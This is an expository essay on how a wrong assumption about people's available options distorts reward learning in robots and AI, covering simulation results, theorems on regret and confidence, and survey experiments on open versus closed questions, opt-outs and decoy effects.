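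For each grid, the team listed every route that was best under some possible reward function. They drew random pairs of route sets from this list, one as the person's actual options and the other as the options the robot assumed, until each class had six pairs per grid, or 24 in total. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their set. The robot interpreted the demonstration with the logit rule, which allows for occasional mistakes, although this person never made any.

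In each case, the team calculated which preferences the robot would infer from the assumed set and from the correct one. They then used the person's true preferences to score the route the robot would take under each inference. Regret is how much lower the route based on the assumed set scores than the route based on the correct set.

The benchmark is therefore a robot that knows the person's options but not their preferences. Zero regret doesn't mean the robot did well, since both versions may have done equally badly. Regret can be negative if the wrong set of options happens to lead to a better route.

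| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | – |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | – |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | 24.73 |

The median loss was zero in every class, so a wrong set often made no difference to the robot's performance. The averages differ because of a minority of bad cases, especially in B3, where the mean loss was about as large as the value of reaching the goal. These averages are rough. The worst B3 case accounts for half of that class's mean, which would be about 1.07 without it. That is still well above the mean for any other class, but 24 cases are too few to say how much worse B3 mistakes usually are.

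### How a demonstration can teach the opposite of the truth

The worst B3 cases arise when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes. The robot then concludes that the person wanted whatever made that option bad.

Suppose a person who dislikes lava can take a route across five squares of it or a route across six, and chooses the five-square route. The robot initially considers it equally likely that the person loses one point or gains one point for each square of lava. With β at 1, the robot's conclusion depends as follows on which routes it assumes were available.

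| Assumed routes, by squares of lava | Belief that the person dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| 5 and 6 (correct) | 73% |
| 1, 2, 5 and 6 (class B2) | 5% |
| 1, 2 and 5 (class B3) | 1% |

Freedman and colleagues attribute the gap between B2 and B3 to the options that the person actually rejected. In B2, the assumed set includes all of these, so if the person had more than one option, the set contains something worse that they turned down. In B3, the assumed set may contain nothing worse. In their example, a person with two poor routes picks the one with slightly less lava. Given a B2 set, the robot correctly learned that the person dislikes lava but wrongly learned that they like long routes. Given a B3 set in which the chosen route was the longest and had the most lava, it inferred that the person likes both lava and long routes.

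In the table above, however, knowing about the six-square route only lowers the robot's confidence in the wrong answer from 99% to 95%, because the robot still assumes the person passed up two much better routes. B2 mistakes can be nearly as misleading as B3 mistakes when the options the person lacked were much better than the ones they had.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are not a realistic model of human limitations, so they added a fifth grid with a more natural mistake. The simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, since people tend to take the word "goal" to mean the end. The robot treats the goal as just another feature of the grid, so its assumed set also includes a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The person demonstrates a long route through some lava, and the robot infers that they must have preferred it to the lava-free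 one. The resulting regret was 0.666, almost three times the B2 average, although the two sets differed by only one route. The team constructed this single case to illustrate the problem, so it shows that a small and understandable oversight can lead to high regret, but not how often this happens.

### When the mistakes cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Suppose a person would choose the same option, c, from either of two sets, X and Y. Let R(X, c) be the true value that the robot achieves if it interprets c as a choice from X. If the person's actual set is X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is

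$$\text{Regret}(X, Y) = R(X, c) - R(Y, c) = -\,\text{Regret}(Y, X)$$

Swapping the assumed and true option sets reverses the sign of the regret. If the robot is as likely to assume Y when the truth is X as to assume X when the truth is Y, equally likely gains cancel the losses and the expected regret is zero.

The theorem also explains the A3 result. The best option is in both sets, so the person would choose it from either, and swapping the sets produces another A3 case. The theorem predicts an average of zero, and the measured average was −0.001. The theorem doesn't cover B2 and B3, because a person who really had the robot's assumed set would have chosen the better option.

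A wrong option set can sometimes help the robot learn. In class A2, the robot assumes that the person rejected some options they never had. These options are all worse than the one the person chose, so the person would have rejected them if given the chance. The assumed rejections therefore give the robot correct information about the person's preferences.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: the person must choose perfectly and make the same choice from every set in play, and the robot's errors must be balanced between assuming too much and assuming too little. The last condition is the least realistic. According to Jonnavittula and Losey, the standard practice in inverse reinforcement learning is to assume that people can demonstrate anything the robot is physically able to do, so nearly all the errors are in assuming too much. Even if the errors were balanced, the result would be an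 average over many people and tasks. It would offer little reassurance to someone whose own robot had the wrong set, since individual cases in A1 and A2 typically landed about half a point above or below the mean.

### The argument for assuming less

Jonnavittula and Losey study assistive robots, such as arms mounted on wheelchairs. Their main example is a user who wants to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints and the user has only a joystick. An expert could keep the cup level, but the best this user can do is spill 75% of the coffee instead of all of it. If the robot assumes the user could have shown it any movement, including ones that spill nothing, it infers that they wanted to spill, because they spilled more than most of the alternatives would have. In Freedman and colleagues' terms, this is a B2 mistake.

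Jonnavittula and Losey use four propositions to answer whether a robot that is bound to get the option set wrong should assume too many options or too few. The first three assume that the user always gives the best demonstration they can and that the robot knows this. Each demonstration then rules out every reward function under which some other option in the assumed set would have been better.

Their first proposition is that a robot that overestimates the user's abilities becomes at least as confident as one that knows the user's actual options, while a robot that underestimates those abilities is at most as confident. Overestimating usually makes the robot more confident, because a larger assumed set of options gives it more grounds for ruling out reward functions.

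The second and third propositions compare the worst cases. A robot that assumes too many options can rule out the user's true reward function and become certain of a wrong one, while a robot that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing, like the peanut robot when its assumed set held only one pack. For an arm that carries hot drinks, learning nothing seems clearly better, if the robot does something harmless when unsure.

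One might hope to avoid the guesswork by waiting for users to reveal what they can do. Every demonstration is, after all, something that the user was able to show. The fourth proposition explains why this takes too long. People who are trying to teach a robot show it good examples, not the full range of their abilities. If the user follows the logit rule with n options, and values run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then the probability that the worst option appears at least once in N demonstrations is at most

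$$1 - \left(\frac{n - 2 + e^{\beta}}{n - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right)^{N}$$

Suppose the coffee user can only tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5. After 50 demonstrations, the probability that the robot has seen the cup flipped over is at most 29%. Until the robot sees a flip, it has no example of the worse alternative that would show the user was trying to keep the coffee in by tilting the cup.

### Generating the alternatives

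Jonnavittula and Losey's solution is to have the robot generate the missing alternatives itself. It starts with the user's demonstrations and uses three methods to produce similar or simpler movements, assuming that someone who could give the demonstrations could also have made these movements.

- **Noise.** The robot bends the demonstrated path slightly at random, as if the user's hand had slipped on the joystick.
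- **Sparser inputs.** It looks for a path close to the demonstration that the user could have produced with less use of the joystick. Formally, it minimises the squared distance from the demonstration plus a penalty on the total size of the inputs.
- **Steadier inputs.** It does the same with a penalty on changes in the input, which yields paths that the user could have produced by holding the joystick in roughly the same position.

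The robot then applies the logit rule as usual, with the demonstrations and these alternatives as the assumed set. In the coffee example, a user who lets go of the joystick or holds it still will spill more than one who keeps correcting. The demonstration keeps the cup more upright than these lower-effort movements do, so the robot infers that the user wants it upright and can then do better than the user did.

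In effect, the method treats effort as a sign of intention. This seems sensible for someone struggling with a joystick, but it could go wrong for a user who is fully in control. Someone who tilts the cup on purpose to pour a little out might produce the same movement as someone trying and failing to hold it level.

The method did well in four simulations, each of which limited the simulated user. In one, the user steered around lava but could see only what was nearby. In two others, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, the user could change the controls only every so often, to mimic human reaction times. In the last, the user guided three cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. Jonnavittula and Losey compared their method with a robot that was given the user's real options, one that assumed the user could demonstrate anything, and one that added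 only the noisy alternatives. Their robot learned what the user wanted from flawed demonstrations. The robot that assumed unlimited ability was overconfident, and the two with small option sets were cautious, as the first proposition predicts. The simulated users were not perfectly rational, so the pattern seems to hold beyond the proof's assumptions.

They then ran a study with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. There were three tasks, each with a built-in obstacle:

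- dropping rubbish into a bin behind a barrier, when the arm had to rotate to get past and the joystick could not rotate it
- stacking a marker precisely while the researchers added random noise to the arm's movements
- carrying coffee upright when moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup

Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The robot that assumed unlimited ability learned to reproduce the students' demonstrations, including their flaws. Adding noisy alternatives was not enough to reveal what the students meant. The robot that also considered simpler alternatives came closest to the true reward and had the lowest regret, measured as the shortfall from the best possible movement. That benchmark is stricter than the one Freedman and colleagues used. The students also rated this robot higher in a survey, and one called it "the only one I would trust".

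The study is good evidence that small sets help when people cannot show what they want. But all three tasks made the ideal demonstration impossible, which favoured a method that assumes limited ability. The researchers did not include a task that the students could do well, where a robot might lose useful information by underestimating them. The participants were students using an awkward joystick, not the disabled users the method is meant to help. Jonnavittula and Losey add that the method needs tuning, and that this tuning may depend on the setting.

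### Many options or few?

Freedman and colleagues base their advice on two observations. In class A2, where the robot assumes too large a set but the person had the best option, regret was slightly negative. Class B3, where the results were disastrous, can occur only if the robot leaves out some of the person's options, which is less likely when it assumes a large set. They had not yet tested this suggestion.

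Their own figures only partly support it. If the person really had every option in the assumed set, the mistake is always in class A1, with a mean regret of 0.04. If the assumed set is too large, the mistake may be in A2, with a mean of −0.04, or in B2, with a mean of 0.228. On these averages, the large set does worse once B2 accounts for more than about 30% of cases. B2 could easily exceed that share for an assistive robot whose users often cannot do what they want. The threshold is only illustrative, since the difference between 0.04 and −0.04 is well within the noise of 24 cases.

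Jonnavittula and Losey's position also has a weakness, because their propositions cover a robot that assumes some but not all of the user's real options, and no others, which no designer can guarantee. A robot that aims for a small set may include a movement the user could not have made while leaving out many that they could, which is how B3 mistakes happen. For example, a random deformation of the coffee demonstration might hold the cup straighter than the user was able to. Generating alternatives close to the demonstration should keep such errors small, but it does not rule them out.

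Which options the robot assumes may matter more than how many. In the lava example, the robot went wrong because it assumed two good routes that the person didn't have. Adding the bad route that the person had rejected raised its belief in the right answer from 1% to 5%, and also removing the two good routes raised it to 73%. A designer should therefore be fairly generous in including alternatives worse than what the person did, but much more careful with those that look better. This is difficult because the robot is still learning what the person values, so it can't yet tell which alternatives are better. One compromise would be a robot that stays uncertain about the option set, like the version of the peanut robot that allowed for an inattentive shopper, but neither paper tested this.

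### A conflict over confidence

The two papers also disagree about how assuming too few options affects a robot's confidence, which looks like a factual question. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes a robot underconfident, while Freedman and colleagues report that it made their robot overconfident.

Both papers measure confidence by entropy, which is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and falls to zero as one of them becomes certain. Freedman and colleagues subtract the robot's entropy under the assumed set from its entropy under the correct set, so a positive difference means overconfidence. They report an average of 0.256 for A1, where the assumed set is too small, and −0.256 for A2, where it is too large.

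A simple case agrees with Jonnavittula and Losey. A person chooses c when d is also available. Under one hypothesis, c is worth 1 point more than d, and under the other it is worth 1 point less. With β at 1, a robot that accounts for both options assigns 73% probability to the first hypothesis, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty. A robot that assumes c was the only option learns nothing and stays at 1 bit. Assuming the smaller set makes the robot less confident, and Freedman and colleagues' measure would be −0.16.

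An explainer, *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, gives an intuition for the opposite result. It suggests that a robot with a small option set grows more confident when it sees the best option chosen, because it knows of few alternatives. However, under the logit rule, a choice usually gives more information about a person when they turned down more alternatives.

That isn't true in every case, though. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof assumes a perfectly rational chooser, while Freedman and colleagues' robot allowed for noise, and with noise a smaller set can produce more confidence. Suppose there is a third option, e, and both hypotheses agree that c is the best. Under the first hypothesis, d is 0.1 points behind c and e is 5 points behind. Under the second, d is 5 points behind and e is 0.1 points behind. With β at 1, a robot that considers all three options finds the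 choice of c equally likely under both hypotheses, so its uncertainty stays at 1 bit. A robot that leaves out e compares c only with d. It finds the choice of c more likely if d is far behind, so it gives the second hypothesis a probability of 65%, and its uncertainty falls to 0.93 bits. The reported overconfidence is therefore possible, but it isn't obvious why it would dominate across 24 cases.

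A sign error could also explain the discrepancy. If the entropy figures had the opposite sign, the results for A1, A2 and B2 would all match the proof. The regret figures for A1 and A2 also contain a minor oddity. The lower quartile should never exceed the upper one, but the paper gives 0.1664 as the lower quartile and 0 as the upper for A1, and 0 and −0.1664 for A2. The version in the workshop proceedings has the same figures. Reversing the sign of every number after calculating the quartiles would produce this order, but so would mixing up the columns. None of this proves that the entropy results are wrong, and the discrepancy remains unresolved. Until someone reruns the experiment, it seems unwise to rely on the claim that small sets make robots overconfident.

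The large losses in class B3 do not depend on how this turns out, but the outcome could weaken the case for large sets, which relies partly on the small negative regret in A2.

### Later work

Losey's laboratory has since built on the idea of comparing what people do with nearby alternatives. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) applies it to neural reward models. Their robot generates variations on a person's demonstration or correction and learns to score the original above the variations. Earlier methods needed a list of the features that might matter, such as the angle of a chair leg, but this one learns the reward from scratch. In their experiments, it learned tasks more accurately than the methods they compared it with, particularly when the task was new to the robot.

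*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) also considers the size of a set, but its set contains actions that the person may have meant to take, rather than options that they passed over. The robot can treat any action within a certain radius of the demonstrated one as the intended action, and it looks for a simple pattern that fits. With a radius of zero, it copies the person exactly, while with an unlimited radius, any consistent behaviour fits, however little it resembles the demonstrations.

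Sagheb and Losey varied the radius using demonstrations from 20 people in three simulated tasks. As the radius grew, performance first improved and then declined. They warn that a radius much larger than people's actual errors can do worse than simply copying the demonstrations, and they recommend larger values for novices and smaller ones for experts. The same participants taught a real robot arm to play air hockey, and it hit the puck more often with this method than with three alternatives. This supports fitting the set to the person's skill, but it does not settle whether a robot should overestimate or underestimate the options that people rejected.

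Two other papers study how accurate a model of human behaviour needs to be in general. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the learned reward. In its experiments, however, the learned reward consistently improved as the model became more accurate. This suggests that a better guess at people's options is useful even if it is imperfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses theoretically how small the error must be for a learner's conclusions to be reliable. It cites Freedman and colleagues for the point that a wrong choice set can be catastrophic.

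*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reverses the problem by assuming that the learner knows the reward and must infer which options were unavailable. The method looks for constraints that would rule out attractive routes nobody took, since removing those routes from the denominator of the logit rule makes the observed behaviour more probable. If walkers who are known to be in a hurry all go around a lawn, they are probably not allowed to cross it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also infers constraints from a known reward. A learner that knows neither the reward nor the constraints has a harder problem, because walkers who are allowed to cross the lawn but dislike wet grass would take the same path.

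Another remedy is to ask the person. Freedman and colleagues proposed that a robot could check its assumed set of options with the person when a choice looks implausible. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a robot asks targeted questions because it learns much more from demonstrations about some features of a task than about others.

### An AI that misreads the menu

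In all these cases, a person chooses and a machine misjudges the options. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, reverse the roles. A person gives an AI agent a menu and asks for a recommendation, the AI may misread the menu, and an observer tries to infer the AI's preferences from its recommendations. In their example, a person asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The AI interprets economics more broadly than the person does and recommends an article from a political science journal.

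In their model, the AI turns each menu S into an interpreted menu I(S), which may omit some options in S and add others. It then recommends its favourite option from I(S). The only restriction is that if one menu contains another, its interpreted version must contain the other's. For instance, an AI that knows economics is a social science must count everything it regards as economics as social science.

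This restriction makes it possible to infer some preferences. Suppose the AI recommends y from a short menu and x from a longer menu that includes everything on the short one. It must have been considering y when it recommended y, and by the restriction it was still considering y when it recommended x, so it prefers x to y. Kops and Tsakas prove that such comparisons, together with what follows from chaining them, reveal everything that can be known about the AI's preferences, but they often leave some preferences unknown. An AI's recommendations may all agree with a person's preferences even though its own preferences differ from theirs.

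Under a stronger restriction, the observer can work out the AI's full ranking. The restriction is that one interpreted menu contains another only when the real menus do too. Kops and Tsakas show that the only misreading still possible is a consistent relabelling, in which the AI always mistakes each option for the same other option. But an AI can meet this condition and still give useless advice. In one of their examples, the AI ranks x above y and y above z, but it reads x as y, y as z and z as x. When offered y and z, it reads the menu as z and x and recommends x, which is not on the menu. It recommends an unavailable option for four of the seven possible menus, although its preferences are consistent.

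Checking that the AI always recommends something from the menu is also not enough. Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer who knows only this can infer nothing about the AI's preferences from its recommendations. As with inattentive shoppers, the AI may have overlooked everything except what it recommended.

The model is purely theoretical. Its basic restriction fits an AI that misunderstands a category, but not one that loses track of items in long lists, since such an AI might consider an option on a short menu and miss it on a longer one.

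Kops and Tsakas also assume that the AI always gives the same answer to the same menu, and suggest extending the model to AIs whose answers vary. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) shows what data on such an AI could look like. It had two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, choose from 8,807 menus drawn from a set of 18 Apple Watches, with 2,000 queries per menu and the items in random order each time. The aim was to test whether a fixed mixture of rankings could explain how often each model picked each watch, mainly to show that a new algorithm could handle a test of this size. Such a test assumes that the model chose from the menu as written, so a model could fail it because its preferences change from menu to menu or because it misreads some menus.

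## Experiments that change the list of options

A learner's mistake about which options people had changes what it concludes from their choices. The options people see can also change what they choose. Survey researchers and psychologists test for this by giving different lists of options to randomly assigned groups. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' choices that is too large to be chance must come from the lists.

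Such a difference may arise because one list hid some people's answers by leaving them out, or because it forced answers from people who had no preference. The list may also have changed how people chose between two options that were on both lists, which is called a context effect. A common remedy is an opt-out, such as "neither" or "none of these", that lets people reject every option. The experiments suggest that an opt-out works best against forced answers, does little to recover hidden ones, and can weaken or strengthen context effects.

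### Open and closed questions

A closed question asks people to choose from a list, while an open question lets them answer in their own words. In 1979 the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared the two by asking people what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from a card with five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The other group got the question without the card. Nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the five on the card, according to the *Wiki surveys* section of *Bit by Bit*. Yet virtually everyone who saw the card picked something from it, as Salganik and Levy point out in *Wiki surveys*. Someone who had only the closed answers would have had no reason to suspect that the list was incomplete.

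A poll after the 2008 US presidential election produced a similar gap, even though people could reject the whole list. The pollsters asked which one issue had mattered most to people's vote. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the results:

| | Closed (five issues read out) | Open |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| An answer not on the list | 8% | 43% |

People who heard the list could name another issue, but few did. The list does not seem to have changed the relative popularity of the listed issues much. If few people said they didn't know, the economy beat the other four listed issues combined by about 1.6 to 1 in the open version and 1.7 to 1 in the closed one. Luce independence predicts roughly this result, because it implies that people who lose their first choice will spread across the remaining options in proportion to those options' popularity. A learner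 could have used the closed answers to compare the economy with the other listed issues, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the five issues covered what 92% of voters cared about most.

Answers to open questions can also be misleading. Schuman and Presser also asked people what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. According to *Other problems with polls*, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on the list, but only 4.6% gave that answer when the question was open. A missing option can't explain this gap, because the open question allowed any answer.

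Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, offer several explanations for why open and closed questions get different answers. People have to recall their answers to an open question but only recognize them in a closed one, so a list reminds them of things they care about but would not have thought of. When answering an open question, people also tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and they may be unsure what sort of answer the researcher wants. Open questions are therefore better for finding out what is on people's minds, and closed questions are better for comparing a known set of issues.

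Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested how far a list of options can change people's answers in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, published in *Science* in 1987. They chose four problems that Americans rarely named: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. They asked one group which of these was the most important problem facing the country, and said that people could name a different problem if they preferred. They asked another group the same question without a list. Only 2.4% of people named one of the four problems in the open version, compared with 60% in the closed version. Each group had fewer than 200 people, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

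Most of the 60% seem to have taken the list as a guide to the kind of answer the interviewer wanted, since they probably hadn't forgotten about the state of the schools before the interviewer mentioned it. Schwarz and Hippler argue that people treat a questionnaire like a conversation and expect everything the other party says to be relevant. They also report that people rarely choose "other" even when a survey offers it. Schuman and Scott concluded that researchers should stop using such questions to measure preferences in absolute terms, and should instead compare answers over time and between groups.

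The numbers on a response scale can affect what people report. Schwarz and Hippler describe an experiment in which 132 people reported their daily television viewing. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". On the first scale, 16.2% said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the second. Both scales had a correct answer for everyone, but people don't keep count of their viewing, so they estimated it, and they apparently assumed that the middle of the scale was normal.

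Some comparisons of open and closed questions find much smaller differences. In *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel (2020) review the early experiments and conclude that both formats produced reasonable and informative data. They also cite a 2003 online experiment on the most important problem facing the internet, in which the two formats produced similar rankings. In KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, the economy came first by either method, but foreign policy was third in the open question and seventh of nine in the closed one. The closed version asked people to rate each issue instead of picking one, so the list may not have caused that drop. In a passage from their book quoted by Rosenfeld Media, Schuman and Presser themselves found no strong support for the superiority of open questions, but thought abandoning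 them would be a serious mistake.

### Letting people add to the list

Salganik and Levy designed a "wiki survey", in which people choose between two randomly selected ideas as many times as they like and can add ideas for others to vote on. The New York City Mayor's Office used one in 2010 to ask how to make the city greener, starting with 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 new ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants.

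This result is less impressive than it sounds, because participants submitted so many ideas that they would have filled most of the top ten by chance. Even if the office had approved only 100 of the 464, participants would have supplied four-fifths of the pool, and so about eight of the top ten if their ideas were no better than the office's. The result does show that the original list left out several ideas that people preferred to nearly everything on it. More votes on the 25 original ideas could not have revealed that. Bit by Bit adds that participants' ideas have outscored the original ones in many other wiki surveys.

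The method depends on some participants being willing to write down ideas that are missing from the list. Most did not have to, because once one person had added an idea, everyone else only had to recognise it.

### When people would rather not choose

The Moral Machine is a website on which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each dilemma has two outcomes. For instance, the car might stay on course and kill an elderly man, or swerve and kill a young woman. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, the young over the old, women over men, and high-status people over low-status people.

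Visitors to the Moral Machine website could not say that a self-driving car should ignore differences between the people it might kill. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Their participants could say that a car should favour one kind of person, favour the other, or treat both equally. They overwhelmingly chose equal treatment when the people differed in gender, age or status. Bigman and Gray concluded that the forced choice had made people appear to favour unequal treatment.

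Awad and colleagues defended their approach in a published reply. Their randomised design gives some protection against forced answers. The website varied the characters at random, so visitors who ignore gender will spare men and women equally often and will not tilt the average towards either. But we cannot tell from the average how many such visitors there are. Suppose that 90% of people want the car to ignore gender, and so pick at random when forced to choose, while the other 10% always spare the woman. Women then survive in 55% of the dilemmas that pit one woman against one man. That figure correctly shows which way the minority leans, but a carmaker who programmed the car to favour women would go against the wishes of 90% of people.

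The equal treatment option sets a rule, not an outcome, so it doesn't settle whether the car should stay on course, swerve or in effect choose at random. It also sounds like the fairest answer, and Pew Research Center warns that people adjust their answers on sensitive subjects to be liked. Some who chose equal treatment might still save the child in a real emergency. Even so, the experiment shows that the original data could not support a claim about whether people want cars to discriminate at all.

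The two-way choice kept people who believed in equal treatment from saying so, and it forced people with no view to pick a side. Surveys usually address forced answers by adding a "don't know" option. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) describes a test of this option in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The survey asked a question about how the courts treat criminals, with and without an explicit "don't know" option. The option affected the answers in 1974, and the effect generally held up when the survey repeated the test in 1982.

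How a survey offers the opt-out also matters. More people say they have no opinion if the survey first asks whether they have one than if "no opinion" is one of the answers. Asking whether they have "thought enough about" the issue screens out still more. In one of Schwarz and Hippler's experiments, everyone who had said they had no opinion still answered the opinion question when an interviewer asked it. Schwarz and Hippler take this as a sign that strong wording makes people expect a difficult question and keep quiet about opinions they hold. But some respondents may equally have made up an answer on the spot, which the screening question was supposed to prevent.

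The answers "neither" and "no preference" are also ambiguous. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes people who find two options equally good from people who cannot rank them. Philosophers tell these apart with the small improvement test. For example, someone may have no preference between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. If the two are equally good, a small discount on the Lisbon trip should make the person prefer it. If the person still has no preference, the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. A reward model that treated every "no preference" as a tie would give the two holidays the same score and wrongly predict that a small discount would sway everyone.

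### The attraction effect

People can have stable preferences among the options they see even when answers are hidden or forced. Context effects are a bigger problem for the logit rule, because adding a third option changes how the first two compare. The following phone plans come from *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024), with letters added.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte |
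|---|---|---|
| A | $11.00 | $3.45 |
| B | $32.00 | $1.60 |
| C | $10.95 | $4.45 |

Plan A is cheaper than B for anyone who uses less than about 11 gigabytes a month, so choosing between them takes some thought. Choosing between A and C is easy, because C's fee is only five cents lower and each gigabyte costs a dollar more, which makes C worse for practically everyone. But C isn't obviously worse than B. The attraction effect is the tendency for an option like C, called a decoy, to increase the share of people who choose A, even though hardly anyone chooses C.

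In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that an option can become more popular when a decoy is added that it beats outright and the other original option does not. This violates not only Luce independence but also what economists call regularity, the property that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. Commuters with different fixed tastes can violate Luce independence, as the red bus showed, but adding a bus can never increase the number who drive. Regularity holds for any mixture of people who each have a stable ranking, so a model with correlated tastes cannot account for the decoy's effect.

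In a well-known experiment from *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered 106 people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could also choose a second, less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%. In groups of this size, a ten-point rise is only about one and a half standard errors, so this result alone could easily be luck. Other experiments have found the effect too, but Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or tried them out, instead of reading tables of numbers.

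Shubatt and Yang explain the effect without assuming that anyone's tastes change. In their model, people are unsure what each option is worth and get only noisy impressions of how the options compare. Comparisons are harder when they involve larger trade-offs. In a simplified version, suppose someone has no idea how the three phone plans rank, except that A is clearly better than C, the decoy. Three of the six possible rankings put A above C, and A also beats B in two of those three, so the decoy raises the person's confidence that A is better than B from 50% to 67%. Knowing that A beats C is evidence that A is a good plan, and the person has no such evidence about B.

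On this account, a learner that saw only the choices would infer that the decoy had made A more valuable, when it had only made A easier to judge. For choices between two options, the logit rule attributes all inconsistency to a small gap in value, but the model implies that people may also be inconsistent because the comparison is hard. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people who faced the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves when trade-off complexity was highest than when it was lowest. If two pairs of options have the same gap in value, but people pick the better option 95% of the time in the easy pair and 65% of the time in the hard one, the logit rule estimates gaps of 2.9 and 0.6.

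### The compromise effect

People also tend to favour an option more when it is in the middle of the range. Simonson and Tversky showed this with Minolta cameras at three prices.

| Camera | Chosen from two (106 people) | Chosen from three (115 people) |
|---|---|---|
| $170 | 50% | 22% |
| $240 | 50% | 57% |
| $470 | – | 21% |

Under Luce independence, the two cheaper cameras would have remained equally popular, at about 39% or 40% each. Instead, the $240 camera went from being as popular as the cheapest one to being 2.6 times as popular. The shift is more than three standard errors, so it is much stronger evidence than the pen result.

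Differences in taste are an unlikely explanation. The $470 camera would probably appeal mainly to people who would otherwise have bought the $240 one, the better of the other two, just as the red bus took passengers from the blue one. The $240 camera's share would then have fallen. Fixed tastes could explain the table only if nearly everyone who chose the $470 camera from three would have chosen the cheapest from two. More plausibly, the $240 camera looked extravagant when the only alternative was cheaper, and moderate once the $470 camera was added.

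This reasoning requires random assignment. In the records of a shop or website, an apparent context effect can arise just because different people saw different options.

Such experiments take time and money, and companies now sell language-model "digital twins" that answer in place of particular people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared twins with their human counterparts in 19 preregistered studies with 1,784 people. They built each twin by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20. The researchers found that the twins were too rational, among other distortions. In an earlier study they cite, twins built this way reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. Context effects are departures from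 textbook rationality, so twins seem a poor way to test whether people show them.

### What an opt-out changes

In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson compared people who had to pick one of the products on offer with people who could also pick none. The option to pick none weakened the compromise effect and strengthened the attraction effect.

Their explanation is that people who are unsure what they want choose the middle camera when they have to pick one, because it is safe and easy to justify. Many of them would rather put off the decision if they could, so the middle option loses much of its support when they are allowed to. A decoy instead gives people a reason to be confident in the option that beats it, so they have less need to opt out. People who would have chosen the other product are more likely to opt out.

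An opt-out keeps forced answers out of the data and removes the part of the compromise effect that comes from indecision. It does not remove a decoy's influence on the people who still choose, and the attraction effect may appear larger than before if the learner drops the refusals. Measuring that effect requires showing the same pair of options with and without the decoy.

Researchers can learn from "none of these" responses that a list is missing an answer, but not what the answer is. These responses are also an unreliable sign of a gap. Most people in Schuman and Scott's experiment picked one of the four unpopular problems even though they were explicitly invited to name another, so a low rate of refusals is poor evidence that a list is complete. To find the missing answer, researchers need to ask an open question, preferably before people see the list, or let people add to the list.

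### Substitutes that a survey leaves out

A refusal can also mean that the person has a better option elsewhere. This is a problem for stated-preference surveys, in which economists ask people which hypothetical goods they would buy at various prices and use the answers to estimate how much the goods would benefit them. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference* examines what happens when researchers overlook real products that respondents see as substitutes. The problem is most likely to arise when respondents can answer "no purchase", because they will compare the hypothetical goods with what they could really buy.

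Suppose a survey describes a new beach resort and asks whether people would go. To them, a trip to the new resort is worth 1 point more than staying at home, and so is a trip to an existing resort that the survey doesn't mention. With β at 1, the logit rule predicts that 42% will choose the new resort, 42% will decline because they would go to the existing one, and 16% will decline because they would stay at home. An analyst who assumes that everyone who declines would stay at home will estimate that the new resort is worth 0.31 points less than staying at home.

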